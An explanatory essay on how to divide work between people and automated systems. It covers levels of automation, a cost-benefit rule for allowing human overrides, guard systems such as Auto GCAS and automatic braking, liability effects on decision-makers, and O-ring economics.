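Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a task into gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. They use a ten-level scale that Sheridan helped devise in 1978. At the lowest level, the person does everything. In the middle, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and one level higher it goes ahead unless the person objects in time. At the highest level, it acts without involving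 the person.

The table applies the stages to a Waymo taxi and to an imaginary paint shop in a car factory.

| Stage | Taxi behind a stopped school bus | Repairing flaws in car paint |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Cameras and other sensors record the bus | A camera photographs each door |
| Analysing it | Software works out whether the bus's signals are on, and may ask a remote agent | Software marks possible flaws |
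| Deciding | Software chooses whether to wait | A worker chooses which flaws to repair |
| Acting | Software holds the brakes or drives on | A robot polishes the chosen spots |

A Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer, but the agent had taken part only in the analysis. In the paint shop, a worker makes the decision, but she can't correct flaws the software missed if she sees only the ones it marked. Going through each stage helps a designer see where a mistake could enter and whether anyone at a later stage has separate evidence of it.

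How much harm a mistake does also depends on whether the automation only warns people or acts by itself. On the Lion Air 737 MAX, one faulty sensor set off a false warning that shook the captain's control column but left him to decide what to do. The same sensor also caused MCAS, an automated flight control system, to push the nose down. The first crew to fly with the fault continued for well over an hour with the column shaking, but they had to stop MCAS within minutes.

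Parasuraman and his co-authors therefore recommended automating the first two stages heavily where the machine is reliable, and requiring a person to approve risky decisions. This makes sense when the person has time to decide. Pilots must follow collision-avoidance instructions because they usually don't have that time.

### Whether the levels predict anything

Researchers have also tried to use the levels to predict how well people will perform. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues pooled 18 experiments and found that more automation improved performance and reduced workload while the machine worked, but people did worse when it failed and were less aware of what was going on. This pattern is called the lumberjack effect because "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall", as Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues put it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack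 Effect*.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that the pattern holds in real workplaces. They point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone but students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Ten of the 12 results from these four experiments showed no relation to the degree of automation. Small experiments often miss real effects, so this is weak evidence that the pattern is absent, but the pattern is still a poor basis for designing a power station.

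They add that practitioners have found the levels hard to use. Several airlines based policies on a fixed scale of levels, then dropped it because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic thrust and other functions on and off in many combinations. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody did.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) also drew on their own experiment with licensed crews in a full nuclear simulator, which they had not originally planned as a test of this pattern. The researchers reported that crews were more aware of the situation with more automation, the opposite of the prediction. They found no effect on workload or on performance during failures.

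Wickens and colleagues reply that this did not properly test whether automation leaves operators unable to cope without it. The automation guided crews through procedures and kept working throughout, while the failure was in a plant valve. The awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the values. There were only eight crews in each condition, and the operators reported feeling more out of touch as automation increased.

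The objection about the valve is the strongest, because the experiment did not measure what happens when the automation itself fails.

The question is still open. A designer can use the four stages to look for weak points, but has to test real crews in a realistic simulator to learn how they will perform.

### A rule for allowing overrides

Whether to allow overrides depends on how often they help, how often they hurt, and by how much. Let *q* be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, *r* the chance that the person corrects such a case, and *B* the harm this avoids. Let *w* be the chance that the person overrides a correct decision, *D* the harm that does, and *k* the cost of oversight per case. Overrides are worth allowing when:

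*qrB* > (1 − *q*)*wD* + *k*

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose the person corrects half of the machine's errors (*r* = 0.5) and wrongly overrides 2 percent of its correct decisions (*w* = 0.02). A corrected error avoids a harm of 100, a wrong override causes a harm of 10, and oversight costs 0.1 per case.

| Machine's error rate | Harm avoided per case | Harm done per case | Cost of oversight | Net result |
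|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Gain of 0.20 |
| 0.2% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Loss of 0.20 |

The person is equally good in both rows, but the better machine leaves her fewer errors to fix and more correct decisions to spoil. When the machine's error rate is about 0.6 percent, her overrides fix as many errors as they introduce.

With the better machine, overrides work better when they are confined to the kinds of case where errors cluster. Suppose the machine handles 100,000 cases and gets 200 wrong. If 150 of those errors fall among 5,000 cases of one kind, such as roads with temporary cones, its error rate there is 3 percent. Overseeing only those cases gains about 1.2 per case, or 6,000 in total, whereas overseeing all 100,000 loses about 20,000. The designer has to be able to recognise the kind of case in advance, without knowing whether the machine is wrong, as is possible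 with roads that have cones.

The rule leads to a different result when errors are catastrophic. If correcting an error avoided a harm of 10,000 instead of 100, overrides would be worthwhile even if the machine erred only once in 10,000 cases. It can therefore make sense to keep a pilot who almost never has to intervene but stop a buyer from overruling stock software.

Different overrides of the same machine can also call for different rules. At the Allegheny County hotline, investigating a low-scoring call risked an unnecessary visit, while closing a high-scoring call risked leaving a child in danger, so it made sense to require a supervisor's approval only for closing high-scoring calls.

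The numbers also affect one another. As *q* falls, *r* may fall with it, because people miss more of what they rarely see and lose practice at handling it. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, since engineers tend to fix the obvious ones first. If the person in the example caught fewer than about 30 percent of errors, her overrides would produce a net loss even at an error rate of 1 percent. She might also come to trust the machine and make fewer wrong overrides, which would help. But at an error rate of 0.2 percent, oversight alone costs as much as the harm she prevents, so she would break even at best, and only if she never overrode a correct decision.

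A company can estimate *r* and *w* by ignoring some overrides at random, as the car-parts retailer did. It can't do that with an airliner, so it has to rely on simulators.

### Four arrangements

The person's job can take several forms, and each has its own weakness.

| Arrangement | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person monitors the machine | Uber's test car | Attention fades when faults are rare |
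| The machine asks for help | Waymo's remote assistance | It may not ask when it is wrong, and many machines may ask at once |
| The machine guards a person | Automatic emergency braking | It may intervene when nothing is wrong |
| A person can only stop the machine | A Toyota worker's rope | Stopping may itself be dangerous |

People don't have to watch a machine that requests help when it needs it. But the machine has to detect its own uncertainty, and software that classifies a closed lane as open with high confidence won't request help. Designers can reduce this problem by having the software refer some kinds of cases to a person regardless of its confidence, but the extra requests require more staff.

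Stopping a machine takes much less skill than taking over from it, because the person doesn't have to know what the machine should have done. Giving people only the authority to stop it works well when a needless stop does little harm, as is usually the case at Toyota. A stop button is less useful in a taxi on a freeway and no use in an aircraft.

### Machines that guard people

In the guarding arrangement, the person does the work and the machine intervenes only when a particular danger is close. This keeps the person in practice and leaves the monitoring to the machine, which doesn't tire.

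The US Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system is a clear example of how to divide work between a pilot and a machine. Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). The pilot may be unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on something else. Defense One's *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), a sponsored article, explains that the system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it pulls the aircraft up without waiting for the pilot, who can override it.

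Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* counts 12 F-16s and three F-22s. One of the F-22 pilots became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020, in weather that required instrument flying, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. DefenceTalk reported that, before the system entered service, the air force expected it to save 14 F-16s over the fleet's remaining life. The count is already close to that forecast.

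These figures come from the organisations that built or bought the system, and each "save" assumes that the pilot would not have recovered alone. That assumption is safer here than for most interventions, because the system acts only when a crash is imminent. Aviation Week reports that the American navy will also fit it to two types of carrier jet. On 2 December 2026, Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Israel had ordered a system of this kind for its F-16s.

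There is much more data on automatic emergency braking. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety used American police reports to compare cars with and without it. Cars that only warned the driver ran into the vehicle in front 27 percent less often than similar cars without the equipment. The reduction was 50 percent for cars that also braked by themselves, so automating the decision and action stages as well as the warning nearly doubled the benefit. But cars with both functions were hit from behind 20 percent more often, perhaps because they stopped more abruptly. Buyers who chose the equipment may also have been more careful drivers.

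Jamieson and Skraaning note that the standard levels of driving automation exclude automatic braking because it intervenes only briefly. A designer who thinks only in those levels could overlook one of the most successful ways to combine a driver with a machine.

Guards can also cause accidents, some of them fatal. MCAS was meant to stop pilots from raising the nose too far, and so was the software that pitched Qantas flight 72 downwards. A guard needs better evidence of danger than the single sensor MCAS relied on, and the person needs to know that the guard exists and how to override it. A guard also protects only against dangers its designers can define, and landing at the wrong airport is harder to define than hitting the ground.

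### What the rule leaves out

The override rule adds up cases as if they were separate, which hides correlated failure. Staff may be able to manage 200 errors spread over a year, but the same 200 in one afternoon can overwhelm them, so that *r* collapses when it is most needed. The harm may also grow faster than the number of errors. For example, 50 stalled taxis can block every route to a fire, while one is only a nuisance.

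The cost of keeping people's skills is easy to leave out of *k*, because a company pays for simulator sessions and manual practice even in a year when nothing goes wrong. These costs don't fall as the machine improves, so oversight costs more per corrected error. In the example, it costs 20 when the machine errs in 1 percent of cases and 100 when it errs in 0.2 percent. A company that cuts training to save money will lower *r*, but may not find out until the next emergency.

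Liability changes how people use their authority. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a decision-maker who faces an extra penalty for errors made against the machine's advice. Suppose that detaining a defendant who would have behaved well does a harm of 1, and releasing one who misbehaves does a harm of 4. A judge should then release anyone whose chance of misconduct is at most 20 percent, or 1/(1 + 4). If she faces an extra penalty of 5 when a defendant she released against the machine's recommendation misbehaves, she will release only those whose risk is at most 10 percent, or 1/(1 + 4 + 5). Fear of blame would then lead her to detain a defendant with a 15 percent risk, whom she should release.

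McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm should sometimes withhold a recommendation. In uncertain cases its advice is of little use, and a judge can use her own information more freely when she has no recommendation to go against. This is a theoretical result, but it fits Albright's finding that recommendations changed bail decisions by shielding judges from blame.

Responsibility can also create work. In *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, Johnson simulated airliner arrivals and counted separately the monitoring that pilots must do because they remain responsible for something the automation controls. If a designer automates a task but keeps the pilot responsible for it, only part of the pilot's work is removed.

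### People who game a fixed rule

The override rule also assumes that the machine's error rate stays the same when people learn how it decides. If a lender's software approves anyone who ticks "steady income", applicants without one will soon tick it too. *Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) shows that the chance of facing a decision-maker who has discretion can make such answers informative again.

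In a simple version, a loan applicant knows whether he is a strong or weak risk. Either way, he wants the largest possible loan and can claim to be either without penalty. The lender publishes a rule that fixes the loan for each claim. The rule decides some share of cases, and in the rest an official lends whatever she thinks best based on the applicant's claim. Iakovlev judges each arrangement by its worst equilibrium, the worst outcome in which nobody could gain by behaving differently.

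Under full automation, the lender can't count on learning anything from applicants' answers. If the rule offers more for one answer than the other, every applicant gives that answer. If it offers the same for both, applicants have no reason to be truthful and may answer at random.

Now let the rule decide half the cases, offering a full loan (1) for "strong" and nothing (0) for "weak". Applicants will use both answers only if both pay equally well:

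½ × 0 + ½ × (official's loan for "weak") = ½ × 1 + ½ × (official's loan for "strong")

The official's loan for "weak" must therefore exceed her loan for "strong" by exactly 1. Since loans run from 0 to 1, she must lend the full amount to people who say "weak" and nothing to people who say "strong". She would do that only if she were certain that everyone was saying the opposite of the truth. So if applicants use both answers, they all say the opposite of the truth, and the official can tell exactly who is weak and who is strong.

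The rule in this example lends to the wrong people half the time to get the information, which is a lot of bad decisions. That share falls as the rule decides more cases. If it decides 99 percent of them, it has to offer only about 0.01 more for one answer than for the other to balance the official's response. The lender can automate almost every decision, but in the worst case, removing the official's remaining discretion also removes the guarantee.

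The guarantee can be modest. In Iakovlev's example of an insurer with three types of customer, the insurer's payoff is about 0.21 with no information and at least 0.23 with the best mixture. Full automation could achieve 0.27 if customers cooperated but guarantees no more than 0.21.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The applicant wants the same thing whatever the truth is, nobody can check his answers, and he knows the rule and the chance of meeting an official. The official draws exactly the right conclusion from each answer. The model also sets aside outcomes in which everyone gives the same answer, which no mixture of rule and official can prevent. In practice, applicants who are indifferent between two answers may tell the truth, and a lender can often ask for payslips. The official also doesn't need to be human for the mathematics to hold, because a second program that interpreted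 answers instead of following a published rule would do the same job.

### The value of the remaining human steps

Economists ask what a person's part of the work is worth once machines do the rest. In 1993 Michael Kremer proposed a model named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In it, one badly done step spoils the whole product, so the product's expected value is its full value multiplied by the chance that every step succeeds.

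Suppose a product is worth $1,000 only if all ten steps are done correctly, and people do each step correctly 90 percent of the time. The expected value is about $349 (0.9^10 × $1,000). If the tenth worker improves to 95 percent, it rises by $19. Now suppose machines take over the other nine steps at 99 percent each. The expected value rises to $822, and the same improvement by the remaining worker adds $46, more than twice as much as before.

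Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb apply this model to AI in a recent working paper, *O-Ring Automation*. They add that a worker has limited time, so if software takes over two of her four tasks, she can spend twice as long on each of the other two and do them better. Automating one task therefore changes the value of automating the next, and forecasts that add up the tasks AI can do may overstate how many jobs will disappear.

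Automating part of a job can make the remaining work more valuable while reducing the number of people employed to do it. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gives the example of proofreaders, who once mainly compared manuscripts with typeset pages. Digital typesetting removed that task and left the harder work of improving grammar and structure. Proofreaders' wages rose, but fewer people had the job.

The O-ring model also assumes that nobody can repair a bad step later, which is often untrue. It doesn't require the last step to stay human. If a machine could do that step correctly 95 percent of the time, replacing the 90 percent worker would also be worth $46 instead of $19, before counting the savings on her wages. The better the other nine machines are, the more her employer gains from automating her step too.
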